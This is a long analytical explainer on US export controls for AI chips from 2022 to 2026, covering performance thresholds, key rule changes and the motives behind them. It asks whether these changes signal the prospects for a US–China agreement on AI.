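# What changes in US chip export controls reveal about the prospects for a US–China agreement on AI

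## Chip controls, AI talks and what a barometer would have to show

US chip export controls are federal rules that require companies to get a government licence before selling the most advanced artificial-intelligence chips to China. The first broad set came in October 2022. Washington has since tightened the rules, loosened them and tightened them again. Beijing has responded by restricting rare earths (metals used in magnets, electronics and chipmaking tools, and processed mostly in China) and at times by refusing to buy American chips. Meanwhile, the two governments have held occasional talks about the risks of AI.

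On 19 November 2026, a rule came into force that requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same day, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the meeting as very friendly. These events fit poorly with the view, held by many observers, that looser controls mean an AI agreement is nearer and tighter controls mean it is further off. Either the controls were a misleading sign of the talks that day, or they reflected something other than the mood between the two presidents.

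### Why AI depends on a few companies' chips

An AI chip is a processor designed to do the large amounts of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. A leading project needs tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips, and each costs about as much as a car. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts chips and the computing time to run them at 54 to 62 percent of total spending at the leading AI companies for which figures exist.

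Very few firms can make such chips. Chips designed by the American company Nvidia provide over 66 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. China's best-known alternative, Huawei's Ascend line, accounted for roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025 by Epoch AI's count.

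*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) identifies this concentration as one of four properties that make chips a convenient means of governing AI. Large clusters of chips are also hard to hide, because they fill a data centre and draw a great deal of power. Governments can keep chips from a buyer, which they can hardly do with data, algorithms or trained models. Finally, computing power is easy to count. These properties explain why Washington can ration AI chips today and why people who want a verifiable AI agreement tend to propose counting chips.

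Chip scarcity adds to the leverage. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes chip production as the tightest limit on building AI capacity in 2026, so that every chip sold to China is one fewer for an American buyer. CNAS is arguing for restricting sales, but it has a good example to support its point. When regulatory uncertainty stalled sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in March 2026, Nvidia switched the factory capacity to a newer chip with confirmed American orders.

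US control over China's access to AI chips is far from total. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (a unit based on a 2022 Nvidia chip) into China through the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in the country. China could also eventually build its own supply chain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a paper on how governments might control dangerous AI development, gives this as a reason not to rely on chips for leverage indefinitely.

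### How a control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act exempts BIS from the usual requirement to publish a draft rule and invite comments, so a change can take effect the day it is published, without public warning.

BIS first describes the goods it controls. For AI chips, it mainly uses total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers in use. A chip that performs 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. An exporter must apply for a licence to send a chip that meets the description to China, and BIS and other agencies review the application under a stated policy.

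That policy matters because officials normally refuse applications under a presumption of denial, but judge them on their facts under case-by-case review. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in return for a payment to the US government, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) recounts. The legal change came in January, with BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), and was narrower than the announcement. Nvidia still needed a licence. BIS moved the H200 and similar chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review, but only for exporters who certify, among other things, that American customers will not wait longer for their orders and that shipments to China will not exceed half of shipments to US customers. Even so,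 BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, since companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

Chip limits of this kind apply to a product and a country. BIS can also restrict a particular buyer by putting it on the Entity List. Anyone who wants to send a listed company the goods specified in its entry needs a licence, even for many ordinary items that would not otherwise require one. The review policy varies by entry but is "most commonly, a presumption of denial", according to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), which the bureau updated in November 2025. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decides which buyers to list. The first Trump administration relied mostly on the list, and its best-known target was the telecoms company Huawei. An early case showed the list's weakness. Huawei sold its Honor phone business in 2020, BIS never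 listed the new owner's company, and Honor resumed dealing with American suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

None of this would matter much if US law stopped at the US border, since the factories are mostly in Taiwan. BIS closes the gap with the foreign-direct product rules, which treat some goods from abroad as if they were American. Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from a Taiwanese factory. No American is party to the deal. But under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, the chip falls under US jurisdiction if three things are true:

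- The chip meets the description of a controlled advanced chip.
- It is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or a machine essential to the production line is.
- The exporter knows that the chip is going to China or certain other countries, or to a company with its headquarters in China.

The exporter then needs a licence from Washington. Because American technology is used throughout chipmaking, the middle condition is easy to meet. Washington has also negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to bring their controls on chipmaking equipment closer to its own.

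### What would count as an agreement

"A US–China agreement on AI" can mean many things, so forecasters need to specify which kind they are predicting. Most of what the two governments have done or could do falls into four levels of increasing difficulty.

1. **Talks.** Officials meet to discuss AI. In September 2026 the two sides agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported.
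2. **Shared statements.** Both governments put their names to the same principle. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The September 2026 understanding that both presidents would call AI "super intelligence", which Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, described, is about the least that a statement can contain.
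3. **Working mechanisms.** The two governments run something together, with named people and a procedure. The channel for AI-related incidents in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) belongs here once officials on both sides can use it. An agreement to set one up is still a shared statement.
4. **Checkable limits.** Both governments accept a restriction on building or using AI, and each can verify that the other complies. No such limit exists between them. One proposal is a monitoring regime for AI chips, which could support a cap on dangerous training runs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists what its designers would have to find out first, such as how many chips inspectors could not quickly locate, given that some may sit in sensitive military facilities.

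A meeting requires little of either side, whereas a checkable limit would require both to give up something they want and to let a rival verify that they had. So progress on the lower levels of the ladder is weak evidence about the top. The September dialogue could count as fulfilling a forecast of "an AI agreement by the end of 2026", but not if the forecaster meant limits. The trade truce, the late-2025 arrangement that suspends some tariffs and export controls on both sides, is on no level of the ladder. It is an agreement that affects chips, but it does not limit AI.

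### Barometers, evidence and causes

A barometer measures air pressure, which people can't see and which tends to fall before a storm. An AI agreement depends on something else that can't be seen directly, how willing the US and Chinese governments are to accept limits on AI. Chip controls would be a good barometer of that willingness if the controls changed when it changed, in a consistent direction, and otherwise mostly stayed the same.

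Chip controls change for reasons other than AI diplomacy. In July 2025 BIS dropped its licence requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms, according to the Congressional Research Service. That loosening came out of a dispute over magnets and didn't require anyone to change their mind about AI. Tariff talks, smuggling cases and Nvidia's sales can also affect the controls. Changes in the controls may still reveal something about AI diplomacy, but only after accounting for these other influences.

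There is also a confusion that the word "barometer" ought to prevent and usually doesn't. "Washington loosened the controls, so relations must be improving" is a claim about evidence: the change reveals something that was already so. "If Washington loosens the controls, relations will improve" is a claim about cause. Commentators slide from one to the other within a paragraph, and the difference is practical. If control changes are only evidence, then loosening them in order to get an agreement is like pushing the needle to "fair" and leaving the umbrella at home. A real control change does take chips away from people or hand them over, though, and people react to that. So it may be evidence, or a cause, or both, or neither:

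- *Evidence only.* BIS reportedly held back some actions against China during the 2025 tariff talks. An observer who learns of this learns that Washington wanted the talks to go well. If Beijing never knew what was in the drawer, the restraint itself changed nothing in Beijing.
- *Cause only.* Suppose BIS closes a smuggling route for reasons of routine enforcement, with no thought of diplomacy, and Beijing takes offence and cancels a meeting on AI. The rule carried no news about American willingness to deal, and it did damage anyway.
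- *Both.* The exchange of design software for magnets showed that the two governments could strike a bargain and keep it for at least a while. It also removed a grievance on each side.
- *Neither.* BIS corrects an address on the Entity List.

Dates alone are rarely enough to tell which case applies. A coming summit can prompt both a loosening of controls and a round of AI talks in the same month, even though neither caused the other. Showing that the change in controls was a cause requires saying what would have happened without it. The change can still count as evidence if it was more likely to happen when an agreement was coming than when one was not.

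### The record in dates

The Congressional Research Service gives most of the dates up to September 2025. For the diplomacy of 2026, Ng is the main source.

- October 2022: BIS restricts advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China as a whole.
- October 2023: BIS tightens the limits.
- December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI diffusion rule, which sets chip limits for most of the world. The new Trump administration rescinds it in May.
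- April 2025: Washington requires a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia built to fall under the 2023 limits. In August it approves sales.
- Late 2025: Washington and Beijing agree on the trade truce.
- January 2026: BIS opens the H200 to case-by-case review.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing.
- September 2026: They meet in Washington. The two sides agree on the AI dialogue and the incident channel.
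- November 2026: BIS restricts remote access, meaning the use of chips in data centres abroad over the internet. Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen. The truce now runs to 10 January 2027.
- December 2026: The presidents are due to meet again, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Five questions, in order

To learn anything from the next change on that list, a reader has to answer five questions. Their order matters because a mistake in an early answer makes the later ones unreliable.

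1. *What does the change do?* It may leave Chinese users with more chips, fewer chips or the same number, and the headline is a poor guide. The H200 sales that Trump announced in December 2025 were still stalled the following March.
2. *Who made it, and why?* BIS's name on a rule does not settle this. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), its press release on the November rule, the bureau went out of its way to state that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule and written it.
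3. *How does China answer?* Beijing may retaliate, ignore the change, decline to buy what Washington now allows, or carry on talking.
4. *What does the record say?* Earlier changes of the same kind may have come before AI talks, after them, or at no particular distance from them.
5. *How far should the forecast move?* That depends on the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the change is if an agreement at the chosen level is coming than if it is not. When the two probabilities are about equal, the forecast should stay where it was, however dramatic the news.

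## Establishing what a rule change allows and forbids

An export-control rule amends a legal code. To find out what the rule changes, a reader has to compare what a buyer in China could lawfully get under the code the day before the amendment and the day after. Press reports mostly rely on the announcement, which can differ from the amendment in content or timing. The first broad controls, which Washington announced on 7 October 2022, are a mild example. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the limits on chipmaking tools took effect that day, those on Americans' work for Chinese chip factories on 12 October, and those on AI chips on 21 October.

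The useful part of a BIS rule is usually the numbered amendments at the back, which change the regulations. The preamble, which can run to dozens of pages, explains what BIS is trying to achieve. For AI chips, the amendments mostly concern three provisions: entry 3A090 of the control list, which describes the chips; section 742.6, which sets out the countries covered and the licensing policy; and section 744.23, which restricts particular uses.

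### What to record

Five features of a rule determine how much computing power reaches China: the performance threshold, the licensing policy, the countries covered, the items covered and the volume allowed.

The performance threshold is the computing power at which an exporter starts to need a licence. It has its own subsection below because it gets most of the attention and involves some arithmetic.

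Licensing policy has grades between "allowed" and "banned", and moving a chip from one grade to another can matter more than changing the performance threshold. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) used several grades at once. Advanced chips bound for China faced a presumption of denial, while the same chips bound for most other countries covered by the rule got a presumption of approval. For weaker chips, and for powerful ones not designed or marketed for data centres, BIS created a licence exception under which the exporter notifies the government, waits 25 days and ships if BIS raises no objection.

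An export rule can target a country by where the goods go or by who owns the buyer. The 2022 rule covered chips going to China. The 2023 rule added a headquarters test, so sellers need a licence to supply any company with its head office or ultimate parent in China, wherever it takes delivery. Without this test, a Chinese firm could put the chips in its own data centre in another country.

A rule change can cover finished chips, memory, chipmaking tools or remote access. Memory and tools belong in the record even though few AI developers buy them, because they determine how many advanced chips China can make.

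Volume limits are the newest feature of the controls. The H200 rule caps exports at half of US sales. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 remote-access rule applies above a total of 12,000,000 TPP. That threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s.

A change can tighten one of these features and loosen another, so each needs its own direction before anyone adds them up. Chinese users and users in third countries also need separate entries, for reasons that the diffusion rule will make plain. Size is rougher. Three grades are about as fine as the evidence supports:

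- *Small*: the change affects details or a limited set of named companies.
- *Medium*: it opens or closes one product or one route.
- *Large*: it alters what most Chinese AI developers can buy, or what most Chinese chipmakers can make.

These grades involve judgement, and two careful people will sometimes disagree by one step. They should rarely disagree about direction.

### Working out a chip's power

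BIS set the method for calculating TPP (speed times bit length) in 2022, before the measure had that name. The exporter uses the highest speed the manufacturer advertises, at whichever bit length gives the highest product. Only "dense" arithmetic counts, but Nvidia's brochures often lead with speeds for "sparse" arithmetic, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. Those speeds are twice as high, so using them gives double the true TPP.

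The 2022 threshold was 4,800, measured as trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's A100, its leading data-centre chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992. At 8 bits it performs 624 trillion, which gives the same result. The A100 therefore exceeded the threshold by 4 percent, and BIS seems to have set the threshold with that chip in mind.

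Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The A100 measures 826 mm², so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.0. The table gives the TPP and performance density of the main chips discussed here, calculated from Nvidia's specifications. *BIS Reverses Course*, a post by the data-centre contractor Introl, gives the same TPP for the H200. The H20's density assumes that it uses the same piece of silicon as the H100, as most accounts say. Link speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The last two columns show whether each chip fits each rule's description, even if Nvidia launched the chip after the rule.

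| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Covered | Covered |
| H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Not covered | Not covered |
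| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Covered | Covered |

TPP does not measure memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory. The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's TPP but more memory bandwidth, at about 4,000 gigabytes a second against 3,350. Bandwidth matters a lot when a finished model is answering users, because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters over and over. The H20 is therefore much weaker than the H100 for training a model, but considerably closer to it for running one. BIS later took account of this in its January 2026 rule, under which a chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both conditions.

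### October 2022: one word and two new chips

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if its TPP was 4,800 or more *and* its link speed was 600 gigabytes a second or more. The rule included link speed because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, and slow links leave the processors waiting. But the rule didn't cover a chip that fell below either threshold, which is why the A800 and H800 exist.

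Within about a month of the rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its link speed reduced to 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it added the H800, an H100 with slower links. Both chips kept the full arithmetic power of the originals. For most of a year, Chinese companies could lawfully buy a chip with a TPP more than three times the supposed limit.

An observer should code the October 2022 rule as a large tightening. It set a threshold where none had existed and applied a presumption of denial to chips going to China. It also covered chipmaking tools, where the main relief was that BIS would judge an application on its facts if the factory's parent company was American or from one of a group of friendly countries. The rule widened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, and it stopped Americans from supporting advanced chip production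 in China without a licence. The A800 shows only that the threshold itself did less than the headlines implied, so an observer who recorded "China loses access to A100-class chips" in October 2022 would have had to remove that entry by December.

### October 2023: closing the gap and leaving a smaller one

A year later BIS removed the link-speed condition. The A800 and H800 then failed on TPP alone, and the sales had to stop.

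Dropping that test would have left another way around the rule, which the new density measure was meant to block. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the worry that a company could combine many small chips, each under the limit, to match one restricted chip. If an H100 were cut into quarters, each piece would have a TPP of 3,958, below the limit of 4,800, and the four together would do the work of the original. But each piece would have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4. The 2023 rule covers a chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more if its density is at least 5.92, so each quarter would still be restricted. A designer could go below 1,600, but would then need about ten chips to replace one H100.

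BIS also created a second, lower band. Export Compliance Daily, a trade newsletter, gives its limits. A chip falls into it in either of two ways:

- TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92.
- TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The H20 falls outside both ranges. Its density of 2.9 is within the first range, but its TPP of 2,368 is 32 points too low. Its TPP is high enough for the second range, but its density is too low. This must have been deliberate. Nvidia keeps the density down by selling a very large chip with most of its arithmetic capacity unavailable, which wastes silicon.

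The October 2023 rule greatly tightened controls on Chinese users. It took away the two best chips they could lawfully buy and, through the headquarters test, extended the controls to Chinese companies abroad. The tightening was smaller for third countries, which now needed licences that BIS expected to approve. The same document also loosened some controls. Baker McKenzie point out that BIS excluded certain chips not made for data centres, such as some high-end gaming processors. A separate rule published with it restricted more chipmaking tools.

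### December 2024: no new threshold

The December 2024 package left the thresholds for AI processors alone. An observer who tracked only TPP would have recorded no change at all.

The package was still one of the larger tightenings, because it targeted China's ability to make its own chips. It covered 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software tool, according to BIS's summary of the rules. It also covered high-bandwidth memory, which all the chips in the table above and Chinese AI chips need. The controls apply to memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, according to WorldECR (2024), a journal on export controls. Two new foreign direct product rules extended US controls to certain tools and other goods made outside the United States.

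A companion rule put 140 organisations on the Entity List. Friedman and O'Casey (2024), in *Bureau of Industry and Security Final Rule Focuses on Advanced-Node Integrated Circuit*, also note that BIS removed three companies from its "validated end-user" programme, which lets approved factories in China receive American goods without a licence for each shipment.

The effect of adding a company to the list depends on what it was buying and whether a sister company can buy it instead, so the total of 140 additions is a poor guide to the measure's severity. The memory threshold takes up only one line, but it restricts every maker of advanced AI chips in China. The table at the end of this section lists the two rules separately and grades the memory threshold higher.

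### January 2025: a world rule with China at the edge

BIS issued the AI diffusion rule in the last week of the Biden administration. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes its three tiers. Exports to close allies, in the first tier, would be exempt from licensing. Exports to countries in the second would need licences, with a presumption of approval. China was in the third, with a presumption of denial. The rule also restricted the export of model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, which are needed to run a copy of it. Another aim was to limit Chinese use of data centres abroad.

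The rule did not change the licensing policy for chips shipped to China. Its new restrictions applied mainly to other countries. They would have made it harder for Chinese users to rent or divert American chips through third countries, but not immediately, because companies had four months, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of the rule.

A less well-known rule, issued the next day, probably affected Chinese chip designers more. BIS (2025) set new checks for the factories that make and package advanced chips. A factory must now presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless the designer is on an approved list or the evidence shows otherwise. The designer's own assurance is no longer enough. Miller & Chevalier note that this due-diligence rule remained in force after BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule.

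### May 2025: what the rescission rescinded

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the diffusion rule, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding it. Anyone who read the announcement quickly and used chip controls to gauge the prospects for a US–China agreement would have recorded a loosening, probably a big one, and raised their estimate of the chance of an agreement.

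The first difficulty is that the rule was still law after Commerce issued its press release about rescinding it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, reviewed the episode a year later in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) and found two versions of the release. The web page stated that Commerce had "announced" a rescission, and the PDF stated that Commerce had "initiated" one. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. The immediate change was that officials were instructed not to enforce it. GAO concluded that this instruction was a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

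Even specialists got the diffusion rule's legal status wrong. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), a law firm's alert from that week, told clients that BIS had "formally rescinded" the rule. A month later, Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025) quoted a speaker who called relying on a website notice that contradicted a published regulation "a really scary place to be". Officials had apparently told some companies that they could keep using the rule's new licence exceptions, even though its prohibitions were not being enforced. The fear was reasonable because, as the law firm Pillsbury warned, the government has five years to bring a case.

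BIS tried to fix this with a final rule, which it sent to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew in mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The formal rescission came only in November, in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule meant mainly to tighten controls on China.

Buyers in second-tier countries gained from the May 2025 rule change because they escaped licence requirements that would have taken effect that week. A buyer in China who wanted an H100 faced a presumption of denial on both 12 May and 14 May. Chinese companies renting chips abroad benefited by keeping an option they were about to lose, but this cancelled tightening gave them no more access than they had the day before. An observer should record cancelled tightenings separately from actual loosenings,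 because they reveal something about policy without expanding anyone's access to chips.

The same announcement included guidance on three of Huawei's Ascend chips, the 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably produced them with American technology and without the necessary licence, and American law forbids anyone to deal in goods that have moved unlawfully. Crowell & Moring read the guidance as banning anyone, American or not, from using, selling or financing the chips. Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* describes it as guidance on the *risks* of using them. Under either reading, the guidance makes Huawei's chips harder to sell abroad. The package can fairly be called a loosening for a data-centre company in a second-tier country, but not as a signal to China. From Beijing, it looked like an unchanged ban on American chips plus a new campaign against Chinese ones.

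A complication surfaced a year later, when BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is in China, wherever that company is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that this may have ended an 18-month gap in which Chinese firms' foreign units could buy Blackwell chips without a licence, and that Trump administration officials disputed whether any gap had existed. The dispute probably arose because the rescission of the diffusion rule was half-finished. The rule had overwritten the older licence requirements, and BIS was not enforcing their replacements, so a seller could claim that no enforceable text covered a Chinese subsidiary abroad. Morrison Foerster describes the November 2026 rule as one that "restores" the earlier country requirements, which fits this explanation.

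If the gap was real, the May 2025 announcement loosened controls for some Chinese buyers, though only through a drafting accident. An observer should record the extra access as an effect of the change, but hesitate to infer from it that anyone in Washington wanted to be friendlier to China.

### When the rule stays the same

Buyers' access to chips can change even when the legal text doesn't, most often because of licensing delays. An application left pending for six months has the same effect as a six-month refusal, whatever the licensing policy. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Still Discussing Replacement for AI Diffusion* (2025) reported on long licensing times in June 2025, and Miller & Chevalier found that average processing slowed over the following year, amid heavy staff turnover and a long government shutdown. Neither the turnover nor the shutdown had anything to do with China, so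 a slowdown of this kind restricts buyers without indicating what Washington intends.

Outsiders have trouble measuring how long licensing takes. During the consultation on the 2022 rule, one commenter asked BIS to publish how many applications were pending, how many it had returned without a decision and how many it had approved with conditions. BIS replied that the law generally requires it to keep such information confidential. Most of what the public knows about licensing times therefore comes from officials' passing remarks and companies' complaints, and the complaints overrepresent slow decisions.

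Enforcement is easier to see. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking tools, agreed to pay about $252 million for re-exporting equipment from South Korea without licences. Its compliance staff had reasoned that assembling and testing the machines in Korea made them foreign. In June BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million for sales to Huawei, under a foreign-direct product rule that dates from 2020. Miller & Chevalier, which describes both cases, adds that BIS received an extra $44 million for enforcement in the 2026 budget year and has asked for $215 million more, which would more than double the enforcement team. Such penalties make exporters more careful, sometimes excessively so. Commenters on the 2022 rule told BIS that smaller firms would not understand the text and would turn down legal sales.

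The effect of a rule change also depends on how much notice buyers get. BIS explained in 2023 that it had given almost no notice in 2022 because a six-month delay would have let Chinese factories buy the tools they needed and stockpile parts. A tightening announced well in advance gives buyers a reason to order before it takes effect, so Chinese imports may rise before they fall.

Finally, an unchanged rule can have a different effect as chips improve. A threshold of 4,800 was 30 percent of the H100's TPP, but it is 13 percent of the TPP of Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, which is about 36,000. If BIS leaves the threshold unchanged, the gap between the chips that China may freely buy and the best available will keep growing. The volume cap on the H200 depends on American purchases of the same chip, so the ceiling on Chinese purchases stops rising once American customers move on to newer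 chips. Progress in China has the opposite effect, because an unchanged American limit withholds less as Huawei makes better chips and more of them.

A forecaster therefore needs separate records of changes in the text of the rules and changes in their effect. The text provides indisputable dates. The record of effects is less complete, but it includes much of what Chinese buyers experience.

### The changes, 2022 to 2026

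The table lists the main changes to the chip controls and, from December 2024 onward, the larger Entity List batches. For the minor entries, the source for the extension to Macau is a later BIS notice, and the source for the April 2024 corrections is Visual Compliance's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024). Most of the entries for 2025 and the first half of 2026 come from Miller & Chevalier.

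The count excludes a June 2026 US order that restricted foreign access to two models from the AI company Anthropic, because the order did not affect the supply of chips. The grades describe each change when it was made, compared with the day before. Entries note when a rule never took practical effect.

| Date | Change | Chinese users | Third countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad limits on AI chips, chipmaking tools and supercomputer uses | Tighter, large | No direct change |
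| January 2023 | Same limits extended to Macau | Tighter, small | No change |
| October 2023 | Chips: link-speed test dropped; density and headquarters tests added | Tighter, large | Tighter, medium |
| October 2023 | More chipmaking tools covered | Tighter, medium | Tighter, small |
| April 2024 | Corrections to the two October 2023 rules | No real change | No real change |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory, 24 types of tool and two foreign-direct product rules | Tighter, large | Tighter, small |
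| December 2024 | 140 Entity List additions; three validated end-users removed | Tighter, medium | Tighter, small |
| January 2025 | AI diffusion rule | Tighter, medium, on paper only | Tighter, large, on paper only |
| January 2025 | Due-diligence rule for chip factories and packagers | Tighter, medium | Tighter, small |
| March 2025 | 82 Entity List additions in two batches | Tighter, small | Tighter, small |
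| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Tighter, medium | No change |
| May 2025 | Non-enforcement of the diffusion rule | No intended change; possible gap for foreign subsidiaries | Cancelled tightening, large |
| May 2025 | Guidance against Huawei's Ascend chips | Tighter, small | Tighter, small |
| May 2025 | Licence required for chip-design software | Tighter, medium | No change |
| July 2025 | Chip-design software requirement dropped | Looser, medium | No change |
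| August 2025 | H20 sales approved | Looser, medium | No change |
| September 2025 | 32 Entity List additions | Tighter, small | Tighter, small |
| September 2025 | Affiliates Rule: Entity List limits extended to firms that listed companies own by half or more | Tighter, medium | Tighter, small |
| October 2025 | 29 Entity List additions | Tighter, small | Tighter, small |
| November 2025 | Affiliates Rule suspended, with a new start date of 10 November 2026 | Looser, medium | Looser, small |
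| End of 2025 | Three facilities in China removed from the validated end-user programme | Tighter, small | No change |
| January 2026 | H200 and similar chips moved to case-by-case review | Looser, medium | No change |
| May 2026 | Reminder that foreign units of Chinese firms need licensed sellers | No change in text; tighter if the gap was real | No change |
| November 2026 | Remote-access limits, licences for five more countries and formal end of the diffusion rule | Tighter, large | Tighter, medium |

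## Finding out who made the change and why

In April 2025 the US government required a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and by August it was approving those sales. Neither the chip nor the Chinese army had changed in that time, so a forecaster needs to know what did change. The officials responsible gave several explanations, some of which contradict each other.

### Motives and the evidence for them

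Four motives account for most changes to chip controls. Security officials want to keep computing power from China's military and its AI developers. Trade negotiators want something to exchange, companies want sales, and politicians want to look tough on China or to win a fight with each other. AI diplomacy is a possible fifth motive, and the only one that would make chip controls a good indicator of the prospects for an AI agreement. The table shows the evidence to expect for each motive.

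| Motive | When the change comes | Conditions | Who leads | What Washington asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military and AI security | After a discovery, such as a new chip or smuggling route | Limits on users, uses and performance | BIS, the Pentagon, the National Security Council | Nothing from Beijing |
| Trade bargaining | Near trade talks or a tariff deadline | Few, or an expiry date | Treasury, the commerce secretary | Magnets, tariff cuts, purchases |
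| Company revenue | After lobbying, or when stock goes unsold | Payments and volumes | The president, advisers close to industry | Money or market share |
| Domestic politics | Near elections, hearings and scandals | Conspicuous and hard to undo | Congress | Nothing from Beijing |
| AI diplomacy | Near talks on AI | Duties about how buyers build or test AI | Officials who run the AI talks | A commitment about AI |

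Most changes fit more than one row, and some columns are more reliable than others. Timing is the least reliable, because summits, hearings, tariff deadlines and product launches are so frequent that almost any change falls within two weeks of one that could seem to explain it.

Official reasons are also weak evidence of why a policy changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) draws its authority from a law about national security and foreign policy, so it gives a security reason whether it tightens controls or loosens them. When it opened the way to H200 sales in January 2026, it called the step necessary for the "national security benefits" of American leadership in AI. It would have justified a ban in much the same words. A reason is stronger evidence when it embarrasses the official who gives it. To explain the change, it must also point to something that differed between the old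 policy and the new one, and many of the stated reasons do not.

The most useful evidence is what Washington asked for in return, because it has to tell the other side what it wants, and someone usually boasts or complains about the demand afterwards.

### The H20 reversal

The US government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that it would need a licence to export its H20 chip to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters report carried by Fidelity. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, mainly for chips it could no longer sell. It also forecast that the curbs would cost it $15 billion in revenue, according to GDN Online.

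There was a respectable security case for the decision. The Reuters report quotes a policy group's finding that Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, had installed H20 chips in a facility used to train a large model. The group thought that this very likely broke the existing limits on supercomputers and that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had probably broken them too.

The decision also came during a tariff war. By late May Washington had also restricted chip-design software, aircraft parts and chemicals (Gordon, 2025, *U.S.-China chip war*). Aircraft parts have nothing to do with training language models, so the later measures look like trade pressure. The H20 requirement came first and had its own justification, but that justification and trade pressure probably both motivated it.

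The explanations for the reversal are harder to reconcile. American and Chinese negotiators met in Geneva in May and in London in June. After the London talks, the US announced it would lift certain export controls in return for easier access to Chinese rare earths. Members of Congress then asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent whether the administration planned to ease the controls on advanced chips. He denied any "quid pro quo" and said the administration had "done just the opposite", citing the new restriction on the H20 (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

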